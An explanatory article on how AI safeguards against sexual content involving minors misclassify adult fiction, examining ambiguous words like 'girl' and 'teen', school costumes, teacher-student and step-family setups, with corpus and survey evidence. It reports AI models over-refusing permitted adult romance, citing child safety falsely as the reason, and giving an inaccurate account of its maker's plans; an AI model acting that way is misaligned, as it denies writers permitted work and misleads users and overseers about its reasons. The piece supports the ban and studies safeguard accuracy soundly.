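# Adult Fiction Terms That Resemble Signs of Youth in Language-Model Roleplay

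## The rule against sexual content involving minors and the adult fiction it can catch

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can write fiction with a user. Their developers forbid them to write sexual content about minors, meaning people or characters under 18, and the safeguards that enforce this ban sometimes stop fiction about adults as well. Suppose a user is writing a romance between a nurse and an architect, and the story states at the start that both are in their thirties. When the architect calls the nurse "girl" in one line of dialogue, the model stops and replies that it cannot write romantic or sexual content involving minors.

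Every character in that story is an adult with a stated age, meaning an age given explicitly by the user or the text. But "girl" can also refer to a child, which makes it an age cue, meaning a word, fact or setting that suggests a character's age. Adult-coded terms are words and setups that are common in fiction about adults but can be read as cues for a minor. Some part of the system gave the adult-coded term more weight than the stated age.

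### Where a roleplay request can stop

In roleplay, the user writes as one character and the model answers as another, or as a narrator. The user usually begins by describing a setting and a cast. At each turn, the software passes the conversation so far to the model, which continues it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, warns that a ChatGPT conversation can grow longer than the model can process, in which case the software drops part of the history and keeps what is newest and most relevant. In a long story, the software could plausibly drop a character's age, given at the start, while keeping the word "girl" in the latest message.

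A request can fail at four points, though not every product has all of them:

1. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it. The simplest kind looks for words or patterns and takes no account of the story around them.
2. A guard model, which is a separate classifier, checks the prompt against a content policy and returns a verdict.
3. The model itself may decline, because its training taught it to refuse certain requests.
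4. An output check examines the reply before it reaches the user, or while it is appearing, and can cut it off. A guard model often does this job too.

The user in the example would struggle to tell which of these had acted. A refusal in fluent prose suggests that the model acted, and a stock notice suggests that a filter did, but products differ. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that the company's real-time safeguards may block some outputs and that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

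A mistaken judgment about a character's age could have consequences for an innocent writer that last beyond the conversation, depending on which enforcement system acts on it. Anthropic monitors use of its products and may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off people whom it suspects of breaking the policy. It also reports to the authorities when it detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an OpenAI announcement of 16 November 2026 that introduces warnings and temporary pauses in access to ChatGPT, meant to interrupt harmful behavior.

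### The text of the rule

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 sorts disallowed material into prohibited, restricted and sensitive content. The only prohibited content is sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real". The rule has what OpenAI calls root authority, so no developer, user or system message can override it. A model may translate or correct restricted or sensitive text that a user supplies, but not sexual content about a minor. The rule still allows factual discussion in sex education, other non-graphic teaching, and non-graphic accounts of abuse that a person has suffered. In OpenAI's example of a request about a high-school freshman and a teacher, the model should refuse and offer to write about the subject without sexual detail.

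The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the single category in an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and it seems to have remained since. OpenAI published its latest revision on 29 October 2026, and its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganization around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red-line principles unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. In the 2025 text, those red lines include a commitment that OpenAI's models should never facilitate child abuse, with the creation of CSAM as the example. The summary of the changelog in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) mentions no change to the rules on sexual content. This is good evidence that the ban on sexualizing minors continues,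 but it does not confirm line by line that the 2025 wording survives.

Anthropic's rule is in a policy that binds users, whereas the Model Spec describes how a model should act. The policy forbids users to "fetishize or sexualize minors", "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model". Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18 in any jurisdiction, including those with a lower age of consent. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, the current text took effect on 12 November 2026. The ban also covers businesses that build on Claude, and Anthropic states in its guidance for them that it applies whatever the size or purpose of their platform.

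The explicit mention of fiction is newer. Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned "fetishizing" minors without mentioning fiction, although it already named roleplay in a neighboring ban on promoting pedophilic relationships. The older policy also forbade users to "depict" child abuse of any form. The current one drops that verb and forbids users to facilitate abuse. On a plain reading, the changes leave more room for a novel that depicts child abuse without sexualizing the child, and make clear that stories that do sexualize the child are banned.

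OpenAI's published rule and Anthropic's both set a clear line at 18. Neither gives guidance on how to establish the age of an invented character, such as the nurse or the architect, or on how sure a system must be before it treats someone as a minor.

### Why fiction falls under the ban

No real child appears in a made-up story, so applying the rule to fiction needs a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic state the rule in these documents without arguing for it. There are several child-protection arguments for it, and some depend more on disputed evidence than others.

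If fiction were exempt, anyone could avoid the rule by putting the words "write a story in which" before a request. OpenAI reasons the same way elsewhere in the Model Spec, where it forbids political messages tailored to manipulate one person. If the model complied whenever a user claimed to be that person, anyone could get around the policy by pretending. Covering fiction matters even more for a system that generates only text, because stories and roleplay are a large part of how it could sexualize a child at all. Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) mentions that Claude models generated text and did not generate images or video.

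A user can also describe a real child, such as a pupil, neighbor or relative, change the name and call the result fiction. The developer cannot check whether the child is real. If the rule depended on that, the system would have to decide something it cannot investigate.

A third argument concerns how people use the text. OpenAI's account of how it combats child sexual exploitation reports that some users have tried to generate content that appears meant to fulfill sexual fantasies about minors. Unlike a printed book, roleplay responds to the user, adapts to what the user wants and can continue indefinitely. Advocates of the ban fear that such material makes sexual interest in children seem normal to the person using it, or to a child who is shown it by an abuser. Anthropic's policy separately bans grooming and content designed to impersonate a minor.

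Critics can object that it is hard to show that reading or writing fiction leads anyone to offend, and that serious literature, including work by survivors, has long dealt with the abuse of children. Both points are fair, and the second explains why the Model Spec allows non-graphic treatment of the subject. But they do less to weaken the first two arguments, which don't depend on fiction affecting its readers. A developer also loses little of legitimate value by refusing to sexualize a child character, since a story about abuse doesn't need that. The case for applying the rule to fiction seems strong.

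The case for the rule concerns characters who are minors, and it gives no reason to stop a love scene between two people in their thirties. The nearest thing to a reason is that someone may use a stated adult age as a pretext when the writing otherwise presents the character as a child. That possibility justifies checking how the character is written as well as the stated age, but an ordinary word like "girl" still doesn't prove that the character is a minor.

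### The separate limit on explicit adult content

A model may refuse adult fiction for reasons unrelated to children. Under the Model Spec of October 2025, the model by default does not write erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where such content is appropriate. OpenAI's example is a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model should keep the attraction and tension but leave out explicit detail, so a flat refusal would be stricter than the rule requires.

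The ban on sexual content involving minors is a root rule, while the limit on erotica is a system-level rule, which OpenAI can change through its own system messages but developers and users cannot override. OpenAI could therefore allow erotica for some adults without changing the ban on sexual content involving minors.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Model Spec that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version appeared in May 2024, and that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. A user's post on the company's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, shows the confusion that followed. The user expected the change in December and asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT answered that it would never allow explicit content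 again. A model's account of its maker's plans is weak evidence about those plans. OpenAI shelved the adult mode in March 2026.

After the October 2026 revision, the default is less certain than the ban. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update "adjusts some behavioral defaults" but does not specify which ones changed or whether any concern erotica. Infobae's summary mentions no adult mode. It would be rash to quote the 2025 limit as current wording or to infer that OpenAI has lifted it.

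Anthropic's current policy is stricter. Its section on sexually explicit content prohibits depicting sex acts, generating content about sexual fetishes or fantasies, and holding erotic chats, with no exception for adult characters or verified adult users. Other developers set different limits, and xAI has given its Grok models a written instruction on how to interpret the word "girl".

If the user in the refused romance had asked Claude for an explicit scene, a refusal would have been right under Anthropic's policy, but the stated reason, that the scene involved minors, would still have been false. If the user had asked only for a kiss, any refusal would have been wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a related example in which a user asks a plain biological question about intercourse. It marks as a violation a reply that declines on the ground that the assistant cannot generate erotic content.

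The reason for refusing a scene matters even when the scene would be refused anyway. Telling a novelist that a scene sexualizes a child is a grave charge, while telling them it breaks a rule on explicitness only reports a product decision. The two findings can also lead to different treatment of an account. A developer that records both as "sexual content, refused" will not learn how often its systems mistake adults for children.

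### Two errors under an absolute rule

A system that decides whether a scene sexualizes a minor can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the system flags or refuses a scene between adults as if it involved a minor. A missed violation, which statisticians call a false negative, occurs when the system lets through a scene that does sexualize a minor. Over-refusal, a model's habit of declining requests that its own rules allow, overlaps only partly with false positives. If Claude refuses an explicit scene between adults and cites child safety, the refusal is a false positive under the rule on minors but not over-refusal, because Anthropic forbids the scene anyway. If Claude refuses the kiss for the same reason, the refusal is both a false positive and over-refusal.

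The rule against sexual content involving minors has no exceptions, but applying it still requires judging whether a character is a minor, and that judgment can be wrong. People sometimes object that a rule this serious leaves no room for discussing error rates, and that any sign of youth should be enough to apply it. This confuses the rule with the judgment that it applies. A bartender may never serve a minor, but still has to decide whether a customer is 17 or 25. The bartender can ask for an identity card, whereas a model judging a fictional character has only the text.

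A little arithmetic makes the relation clearer. Let *p* be the probability, given everything in the conversation, that a scene sexualizes a minor. Let *M* be the cost of letting such a scene through and *F* the cost of refusing a permitted one. Writing the scene carries an expected cost of *pM*, and refusing it an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Refusal is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

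A missed violation is far worse than a needless refusal, so *M* is much larger than *F*, and the system should refuse well before it is certain. But the word "absolute" can be read to mean that *M* is infinite. The right-hand side then falls to zero, and the system must refuse every scene with any chance that a character is a minor. That covers practically all romantic fiction, including stories with no adult-coded term in them. A developer that allows any romance between characters has therefore accepted some uncertainty, even if its policy allows no exceptions.

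Under this formula, a developer could reduce false positives in two ways. It could tolerate a higher *p*, but this would weaken child protection by letting more violations through. Or it could estimate *p* more accurately by considering the stated ages, the characters' lives and the point of the scene together, which would reduce both false positives and missed violations.

OpenAI counts some needless refusals as failures. Besides the biology question, the Model Spec contains many examples that mark "I can't help with that" as a violation, and it tells the model to assume best intentions when a request is ambiguous and some reasonable readings are acceptable. The published rule on minors does not specify how far this assumption extends to a character whose age is unclear. A written rule also does not guarantee that models will follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated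 AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated text.

### The character's age and the user's age

In a roleplay, the character or the user can be under 18. Developers have rules for both cases, and news about one is easily mistaken for news about the other. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update of 18 August 2026 on appropriate relational interactions with teenagers. These provisions govern how a model treats young users, so they may rule out a romantic scene for a 15-year-old user even if every character in it is 40.

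The ban on sexualizing minors, by contrast, depends on the character's age, so it applies even to a 50-year-old user with a verified identity. An adult mode would therefore have done little for the nurse and the architect. Proof that the writer is an adult can unlock explicit content, but it doesn't show whom the word "girl" refers to.

The user's age is harder to separate from the character's in roleplay than in other writing, because users speak in the first person as their characters. "I'm late for class" might be a line of dialogue or a remark by a student who has to leave. A careful system has to determine whether each such sentence describes the user or the character before estimating that person's age. Everything below concerns the character's age and assumes an adult user.

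## "Girl", "petite", "young" and "teen": what the words say about age

The word "girl" stopped the romance between the nurse and the architect. Dictionaries define it as a female child and also, informally, as a woman of any age, a sweetheart or, in the plural, a group of women friends. "Petite", "young" and "teen" can also describe both adults and minors. "Petite" refers to height and gives almost no information about age, whereas "teen" covers more years below 18 than above it.

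### "Girl" and "boy"

Sigley and Holmes's *Looking at girls in corpora of English* (2002) examined the use of "girl" in five corpora (large collections of real texts or transcripts) of about a million words each from New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom. They found "girl" three times as likely as "boy" to refer to an adult, according to Horton's review of their work in *A Corpus Analysis of Girl and Boy in Spoken Academic English* (2018).

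That ratio means "girl" is weaker evidence of childhood than "boy", but it doesn't give the share of "girls" who are grown women. If one "boy" in twenty is a man, then about three "girls" in twenty are women. If one "boy" in five is a man, then about three "girls" in five are women.

Other research that Horton reviews found that people often call a woman a girl without anyone taking offense, while calling a man a boy would be an insult. Job titles follow the same pattern, since an "office girl" can be eighty while a "delivery boy" is probably a teenager.

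The linguist Sally McConnell-Ginet, in InsideHook's *Why You, A Man, Shouldn’t Refer to Adult Women as “Girls”*, attributes the difference to a wider habit of treating women as not quite fully adult. The Harvard anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, quoted in Salon (2023), says that English has "guys" for men of college age, but "gals" has gone out of fashion, which leaves a choice between "girls" and "women". Her explanation fits a character of 22 well, but it doesn't explain the eighty-year-old office girl, since people could always have called her a "woman".

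In *The company women and men keep*, Gesuato (2003) examined books and journalism in the Cobuild corpus and found that "girl" typically appears near age words such as "little", "teenage" and "adolescent", but also near "married", "lover" and "pregnant". "Boy" shared most of the age words and also appeared near "school", "game" and "play", but Gesuato lists no words about marriage or love affairs for it.

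Gesuato suggests that writers use "girl" for women who are not very young, or that they consider these subjects appropriate even for young females. Both may be true. Under the second explanation, a safeguard can't treat romantic vocabulary near "girl" as a sign that she is an adult. Crime reporting adds to the problem, since other work in Horton's review found that "girl" is often the object of verbs such as "abduct" and "assault", and some of those victims are children.

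Writers often put the age right beside the word "girl". In Gesuato's data, phrases beginning with "of" that followed the singular "girl" gave her age in all but three cases. A system that reads a few words past "girl" will therefore sometimes find the age.

Word frequencies also fit the idea that "girl" is sometimes used for adult women, though they don't show the ages of the people described. Cambridge University Press (2016) counted about 317 uses of "woman" or "women" per million words of general English and 162 of "girl" or "girls", a ratio of roughly two to one. For "man" and "boy" the ratio was nearly five to one. Part of that gap may reflect how much more people write about men. In texts about the Olympics, where most competitors are adults, "girl" was about twice as common as "boy", but in sports writing generally "boy" was more common.

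Horton's own counts are weaker evidence than they first appear. In 1.8 million words of speech recorded at the University of Michigan, "girl" and "girls" occurred 231 times and "boy" and "boys" 130 times. But two talks about women supplied 97 of the 142 uses of "girls". Without those talks, the totals are 118 for "girl" and "girls" and 126 for "boy" and "boys", and about half of the singular "boys" are exclamations such as "oh boy", which don't refer to anyone. Horton didn't count how many of the girls were adults. In one example, their job makes it clear that they are, though nobody states an age. One student mentions "girl professors" and another answers with "male professors".

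This research is good evidence that the use of "girl" for adult women is ordinary English, but poor evidence of how common it is in romance or roleplay. We also can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it (how many times more often a cue appears in violating text than in permitted text), because none of these researchers sorted their texts into those two groups.

### Fixed expressions and terms of address

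"Girlfriend" describes a relationship that someone can have at 15 or at 70, so the word is no reason to think a character is a child, though it doesn't prove she is an adult. "Girls' night" usually means an evening out for grown women. Sigley and Holmes also noted that speakers use "girl" alone to mean "girlfriend", as in hoping for "a girl like you".

A speaker who calls someone "girl" may be setting a tone rather than describing her. Language Log (2025) reports that young women sometimes end a sentence to one another with "bro", and that "girl" is possible in the same position with a different feel. Used this way, "girl" doesn't indicate the listener's age, just as "bro" doesn't indicate that the two speakers are related.

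Partners use "baby", "babe", "my girl" and "good girl" in a similar way. This claim rests more on ordinary experience than on any count, but few readers of an anniversary card would take "baby" to mean an infant. Parents use many of the same words, and "baby girl" means a newborn in a birth announcement but is an endearment in a love song, so the meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. The architect's "girl" is also a term of address.

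### "Petite" and the height of adult women

In the clothing trade, "petite" is a size range for short women. The standards body ASTM International publishes its measurements under a title that specifies adults, *Standard Tables for Body Measurements for Adult Female Misses Petite Figure Type*. ("Misses" is the trade's name for a standard range of women's sizes.) The height limit varies slightly between sources. Apparel Search's *Petite Size Measurements* puts it at under 5 feet 4 inches (163 cm), while the same site's *Petite Sizes* gives 5 feet 3 inches or less.

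Many adult women fall within either limit. Fryar, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults*, report official measurements of 3,307 American women aged 20 and over. The median height is 63.5 inches, half an inch below the looser limit. Interpolating between the published percentiles suggests that about 57% of women are under 5 feet 4 inches and about 43% are 5 feet 3 inches or shorter. Only about a quarter of the people selected for the survey took part in the examinations. The researchers weighted the results to compensate, but no plausible error would make short women rare.

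Height also barely distinguishes adult women from older teenage girls. The median is 62.7 inches for girls aged 14 and 15, and 63.4 inches at 16 and 17, almost the same as for adult women. By the same method of estimation, about 68% of 14- and 15-year-old girls are under 5 feet 4 inches, compared with 57% of adult women. Learning that a character is petite should therefore barely change an estimate of her age.

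A much lower height is more informative, because younger children are smaller. The median height for girls aged 10 and 11 is 4 feet 10 inches, but about one adult woman in twenty is also under 4 feet 11 inches.

Novelists often use "petite" to mean slim as well as short. The clothing trade's definition doesn't include slimness. *Women's petite and regular body measurements compared to current retail sizing conventions* (Kim, Song and Ashdown, 2016) found four body types among petite women aged 18 to 35, with 15.4% of the women in the plus-size group. Adults can be slim, so the novelists' meaning adds little to the case for treating a petite character as a child.

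Unlike the word "petite", a description of an undeveloped body is a real age cue. Most girls are close to their adult height by their mid-teens, after which height no longer indicates age. Puberty also changes the body in other ways, and a short woman has been through it like any other adult. A text that describes a character's body as not yet mature is describing a child, whatever her height. In a sexual scene, that is a serious warning sign, and a stated age of 25 doesn't remove it. A system that treats such a description as equivalent to "petite" will block many stories about short women without getting better at identifying child characters.

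### "Young"

The age that "young" implies depends on the noun that follows it and on the speaker. A young senator may be 40, and a "younger woman" may be 45 if her partner is 60. "Young woman" usually means an adult between her late teens and her thirties, although people also use it politely for a girl of 15.

"Young girl" should count as a stronger sign of youth than "girl", and a much stronger one than "young woman". Sigley and Holmes found that in general English "young girl" was nearly interchangeable with "young woman" and covered teenagers and women in their twenties, while a "young boy" was certainly not an adult. Horton then looked for the adult use in academic speech and found none in a British corpus of 1.6 million words and very few cases in the Michigan recordings. The adult use therefore depends on the setting, and even the range that Sigley and Holmes describe includes minors.

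Some phrases with "young" sound adult but can refer to minors. "Young lady" can be a compliment to a woman, but a parent might also use it to scold a six-year-old. Publishers use "young adult" for books aimed at teenagers, although the phrase sounds like it means someone over 18.

A writer can also suggest youth without calling a character young. *From gorgeous to grumpy* (2014) studies the adjectives that accompany "young" and "old" men and women in the 450-million-word Bank of English, and treats them as secondary age-markers, words that suggest age through typical looks or behavior. One such adjective is weak evidence of youth, but several together deserve more attention if there are no signs of adulthood.

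### "Teen" and "barely legal"

A teenager is a person aged 13 to 19, and five of those seven ages are under 18. If every age were equally likely, a character known only to be a teenager would be a minor about 71% of the time. The true figure in ordinary prose may be higher, since writers have other words for people aged 18 and 19, such as "student" or "young woman".

Pornography sites and studios use "teen" as a category label for performers who are, or are supposed to be, 18 or 19, and some users carry the label over into requests for fiction. Someone can check a film performer's age, but a fictional character has only the age the text gives. If the text gives no age, "teen" describes a group made up mostly of minors, so the system should decline a request for a sexual scene about one. Declining isn't the kind of mistake that stopped the nurse and the architect.

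Sometimes a word like "teen" doesn't describe the current age of anyone in the scene. A 40-year-old woman may have a teenage son who is away at camp, or may remember a band she loved as a teen. The system has to work out whom the word describes before deciding what it implies about age.

"Barely legal" is harder to classify. It has nonsexual uses, such as for a tax scheme or a modified car. As a sexual label, it literally describes an adult, but it presents how recently the person reached the legal age as the attraction. Adults of 18 and 19 have romances like anyone else, and a defender of the label could fairly add that many people repeat this worn marketing phrase without thinking about what it means.

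"Barely legal" doesn't guarantee that a character is an adult, though. "Legal" may refer to the local age of consent, which in many places is 16 or 17, so a character can be "legal" in the user's sense and still a minor under the rule. An author can use "girl" or "petite" in passing, but "barely legal" makes closeness to childhood part of the appeal. The label doesn't prove that the character is a minor, but it does justify checking the scene for childlike emphasis, meaning writing that makes a character's childlikeness the sexual point. Such emphasis can break the rule even when the stated age is 18 or over.

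The table gives both readings of each term and the fact that shows which one applies. A credible adult age clarifies an ambiguous word, but it does not make childlike emphasis elsewhere in the scene acceptable.

| Word or description | Adult reading | Child reading | Fact that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Girl" | A woman of any age, a partner, a friend | A female child | Her stated age, or a life that only an adult could have, such as a career as a professor |
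| "Boy" | A man, mostly in set phrases or as an endearment | A male child, the more usual meaning | His stated age, or proof that the word is only an exclamation |
| "Girlfriend", "girls' night" | An adult partner, an evening among women | A teenager's partner, a children's sleepover | The ages of the people involved |
| "Baby", "good girl" | An endearment between partners | A parent's words to a child | Who is speaking to whom, and their ages |
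| "Petite" | A short woman, often also slim | A small child, an unusual use | Her stated age; height alone cannot settle it |
| Undeveloped body | None in ordinary use | A child who has not matured | The description is itself evidence of a child, and an adult label does not cancel it |
| "Young woman" | An adult, roughly up to her thirties | A polite term for a teenage girl | Her stated age |
| "Young girl" | A woman in her late teens or twenties | A child or younger teenager | Her stated age; without one, the child reading deserves more weight |
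| "Teen" | A person of 18 or 19 | A person of 13 to 17 | A stated age of 18 or 19, or proof that the word describes someone outside the scene |
| "Barely legal" | A person just over 18 | A person over a local age of consent but under 18 | The age in years, together with a check for childlike emphasis |

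## School costumes, teachers and students, step-families and college freshmen

A story can suggest that a character is a child without using "girl", "teen" or any other word for youth. Suppose the nurse and the architect, both in their thirties, go to a costume party dressed as school pupils. They are still adults, but the scene now has a uniform, a pretend classroom and perhaps a joke about detention, which also appear in stories about real pupils. Teachers, stepfathers and first-year students are ambiguous in a similar way, because they appear both in adult fiction and in situations involving minors.

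### School uniforms

An adult character wears a school uniform as a costume for a party, a play or a partner, while a character who is a minor wears one because her school requires it. The uniforms may be identical, so only enrolment at the school bears on the character's age.

Details other than the outfit usually show whether a character is enrolled in school. An adult in costume has a job, while a pupil has a timetable, a homeroom and parents who sign permission slips. Some uniforms in adult fiction belong to characters outside the love story, such as a boy whose widowed father irons his school shirt before going on a date.

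School costumes are probably a minority taste. In *What Exactly Is an Unusual Sexual Fantasy?*, Joyal and Cossette (2015) invited adults in Quebec to describe a favorite fantasy in their own words. Costumes appeared in under 1% of the 372 descriptions, so the researchers grouped them with fabrics and objects. This figure can't give a rate for school uniforms, because it covers every kind of costume and the invitation asked only for favorites missing from the questionnaire. It does suggest that a safeguard will encounter school costumes less often than the word "girl".

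It can be unclear whether the characters are still adults when the text stops showing that they are pretending. A roleplay may open with two adults dressing up, and twenty turns later the characters may be worrying about tomorrow's test and a curfew, with no sign that anyone is acting. Two real adults playing this game remain adults however well they act, but a written scene has adults in it only as long as the text shows them, so it becomes a story about a pupil once the pretence is gone.

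The model can cause this drift itself. OpenAI's 2025 rule forbids the model to "introduce" sexual content involving minors as well as to elaborate on it, so a model continuing a costume scene must not invent a homeroom or a fifteenth birthday for the character.

A costume can also make an adult seem like a child, and some laws and publishers' rules address adults portrayed that way. If the writing makes the character's childlikeness the sexual focus, it isn't excused because the uniform is only a costume.

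Fan fiction adds a complication because a character borrowed from a series set in a secondary school has a known age as well as a uniform. If a user rewrites her as a 28-year-old lawyer, the system has to weigh that stated age against the rest of the scene.

### Teachers and students

In American English, "student" can mean a seven-year-old or a retiree learning Italian. The word describes what someone is doing and gives no age, so the system needs to check where the teaching happens, or whether there is any teaching.

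A teacher and student in a story may be two adults pretending. For example, a nurse plays a strict teacher, an architect plays a student who forgot an assignment, and both go to work in the morning. As with the costume, it matters that the characters have adult lives outside the game and that the text continues to show those lives.

In a story set in a university or an evening class, the characters really are teacher and student. A 45-year-old who falls for her pottery instructor is an adult. A graduate student is almost certainly an adult, and a first-year undergraduate usually is. A secondary school student is nearly always a minor, so the system should refuse a sexual scene unless the story shows that the student is an adult.

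Some requests mention a teacher and a student but not the institution. Private tutors, piano teachers and swimming coaches may teach adults, but many of their pupils are children. The model therefore needs an adult age or details of an adult life for the student before it writes a sexual scene. OpenAI tells its models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", but asking is reasonable here because a character's age is not a trivial matter in a sexual scene.

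A character's age at the time of a scene can also separate acceptable fiction from prohibited content. A woman of 33 may meet her former history teacher at a reunion and begin a relationship with him. Both are adults, so a safeguard that flags the story for the terms "teacher" and "former student" produces a false positive. A flashback that sexualized her at 15 would break the rule against sexualizing minors, whatever her age in the rest of the book.

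Even when both people are adults, a relationship between a student and the lecturer who marks their exams raises a question about power. Many universities restrict such relationships, and a novelist may want to write about that conflict. A developer could refuse scenes in which someone uses a grade to force consent, but the reason would be coercion rather than the student's age.

### How common such roleplay is among adults

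Defenders of teacher-and-student fiction often point out that many adults enjoy it. Surveys make this plausible, but the main ones don't measure it directly.

The best sample comes from Herbenick, Bowling and colleagues (2017), in *Sexual diversity in the United States*. They surveyed 2,021 adults from a nationally representative panel around the start of 2015. About 24% had role-played with a partner at some time, 8% in the past year and 2% in the past month. Men and women did not differ significantly. Role-playing was most common among men aged 25 to 29, at 39%, and among women in their thirties, at 34%. Overall, 37% of adults found role-playing somewhat or very appealing, which is more than had tried it.

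Herbenick and colleagues did not ask which roles people played, so their figure shows only that at most about a quarter of American adults had acted out a teacher and a student with a partner. The true share must be lower, since some of that quarter played other roles. This limit applies to acting out a scene, not to reading or writing one, which may be more common. In the same survey, 57% had read erotic stories.

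Rehor (2015), in *Sensual, Erotic, and Sexual Behaviors of Women from the “Kink” Community*, asked a very different group about roles. She recruited 1,580 women through organizations and events for people with unconventional sexual interests, mostly in the United States. Of these, 1,384 had joined in or watched at least one of ten kinds of role-play. About 56% of this second group had played a part in scenes based on jobs, and the questionnaire gave a boss as an example. A teacher would also fit under that heading, but there is no way to tell how many of the women had a teacher in mind.

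Joyal and Cossette had 1,516 adults in Quebec rate 55 fantasies. Two involved a large age difference, and the questionnaire stated that the younger partner was of legal age. Many participants endorsed these two, but the researchers counted any rating of 3 or higher on a scale of 0 to 7 as endorsement, and 3 meant "weak" interest.

| Survey | People asked | Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
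| Herbenick and colleagues | 2,021 US adults, national probability sample | Ever role-played with a partner | 25.8% | 21.8% |
| Joyal and Cossette | 1,516 Quebec adults, volunteers | Fantasy about a much older partner | 48.0% | 34.2% |
| Joyal and Cossette | The same volunteers | Fantasy about a much younger partner of legal age | 57.0% | 18.1% |
| Joyal and Cossette | The 372 who described a favorite | Favorite involves an authority figure or a celebrity | 4.2% | 7.1% |
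| Rehor | 1,384 women from kink groups with experience of role-play | Took a part in a scene based on jobs | Not asked | 55.6% |

The fourth row counts celebrities along with authority figures, so even that number overstates the interest in teachers, bosses and police officers combined. Joyal and Cossette also acknowledge that people who volunteer for sex surveys tend to be more open about sex than those who decline. Their volunteers were about 30 years old on average.

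The psychologist Justin Lehmiller surveyed 4,175 Americans, a larger group than the Quebec sample, about their sexual fantasies. In *The 7 Most Common Sex Fantasies* (2019), he reports seven themes, including power and submission, novelty, and acts that the culture forbids. Teacher-and-student stories could belong to any of those. He advertised the study as a "survey of sexual fantasies", which probably attracted people willing to discuss theirs.

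When a user asks for a scene in which two adults play a teacher and a student, an ordinary adult interest is a believable explanation, so the system needn't treat the theme itself as a sign of interest in children. However, a safeguard can't determine a particular character's age from the theme.

In the Quebec survey, 3.3% of the 214 men who described a favorite fantasy, or about seven men, wrote about a teenager aged 13 to 17. The number is too small to support an estimate for the general population, but it is consistent with OpenAI's report that some users seek such material. Those users can disguise their requests as a popular adult theme, so the system still has to check each character's age.

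In Rehor's survey, about 36% of the 1,384 women had taken part in age-regression play, in which an adult acts as someone younger, for example as a child with a guardian. The women were adults describing what adults do together. A written sexual scene built on the same idea presents a character as a child and makes that the focus, which is the clearest form of childlike emphasis. A model should decline it, however common the play is among adults, even when the text says everyone is over 18.

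### Step-families

A step-relation does not indicate age. When a widow of 75 marries a widower of 78, their children can become step-siblings at 50, and a man can have a stepmother younger than himself. Whether a step-family scene involves only adults or includes a minor depends on the younger character's age at the time of the scene.

Family words make a character's age harder to judge. "Daughter", "son" and even "child" describe a lifelong relation, so "her youngest child" may be 41. The same words also describe small children, and a system that treats them as evidence of youth will misread much ordinary family fiction as well as the step-family stories.

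Step-family stories are probably popular more because the relationship is forbidden than because it suggests youth. A step-relation gives the writer a taboo without a blood relation, along with a shared house, a secret and relatives who would be appalled. It's also easy to set up, since one word in the first line can establish it. This explanation fits with Lehmiller's inclusion of forbidden acts among his seven themes, though that theme covers much more than families.

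The available counts of interest in family themes don't separate step-relations from blood relations. Joyal and Cossette cite Ogi Ogas and Sai Gaddam's compilation of internet searches from July 2009 to July 2010, in which incest was among the 20 most popular sexual topics. Young, educated men made a disproportionate share of those searches. In Rehor's survey, about 23% of the 1,384 women who had role-played had taken a part in an incest fantasy. They number roughly 315, or a fifth of all 1,580 women surveyed.

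"Youth" ranked above incest in the same search data, and a story can combine the two. So a system can't assume that a user who asks for a step-family story wants only the taboo of the family tie.

A refusal may still be right when both characters are adults, but for reasons other than age. OpenAI's 2025 limit on erotica also covers "depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities", with exceptions for artistic and other suitable contexts. Laws on relationships between adult step-relatives vary from place to place. If a stepfather threatens to throw his adult stepson out of the house unless he complies, the scene depicts coercion wherever it takes place. A developer may also choose to exclude incest themes from its product.

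None of these reasons concerns a child, and the refusal should reflect that. Suppose a model declines a scene between step-siblings aged 34 and 36 and cites the rule on minors. If the developer later uses that record to tune a classifier, the classifier may learn that "stepbrother" indicates a child. The model could instead say that it doesn't write sexual scenes between family members, which would be accurate and just as firm.

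The younger character's age remains in doubt when the story gives only the older character's age. A 50-year-old man's stepdaughter could be 8 or 30. Living at home doesn't show that she is a child, because many adults live with their parents, but a bedtime or a ride to school points strongly to one. If her stepfather has raised her since she was six, a scene set when she is 30 still involves two adults, however disturbing a reader may find it, but sexualizing any part of her childhood would break the rule on minors.

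### College freshmen

In the United States, "freshman" means a first-year student in either high school or college. High-school freshmen are usually 14 or 15, while college freshmen are usually 18 or 19, though some are much older. In fiction about adults, a college freshman is often living away from parents for the first time and meeting new people, which explains the setup's appeal without reference to childhood.

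"College" doesn't guarantee that a student is 18, because some freshmen start at 17. In much of the United States, children start kindergarten if they turn five by about 1 September, and they finish high school thirteen school years later. A child on that schedule turns 18 by about 1 September of the year they start college. If a college opens in mid-August and birthdays fall evenly through the year, about one on-schedule freshman in twenty-five is still 17 on the first day.

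New York City uses a later cutoff. Children there start kindergarten in September of the calendar year in which they turn five, so those with birthdays from September to December start at four and reach college thirteen years later at 17. On the same assumption about birthdays, they make up about a third of on-schedule freshmen in early September, and all of them turn 18 by the end of December.

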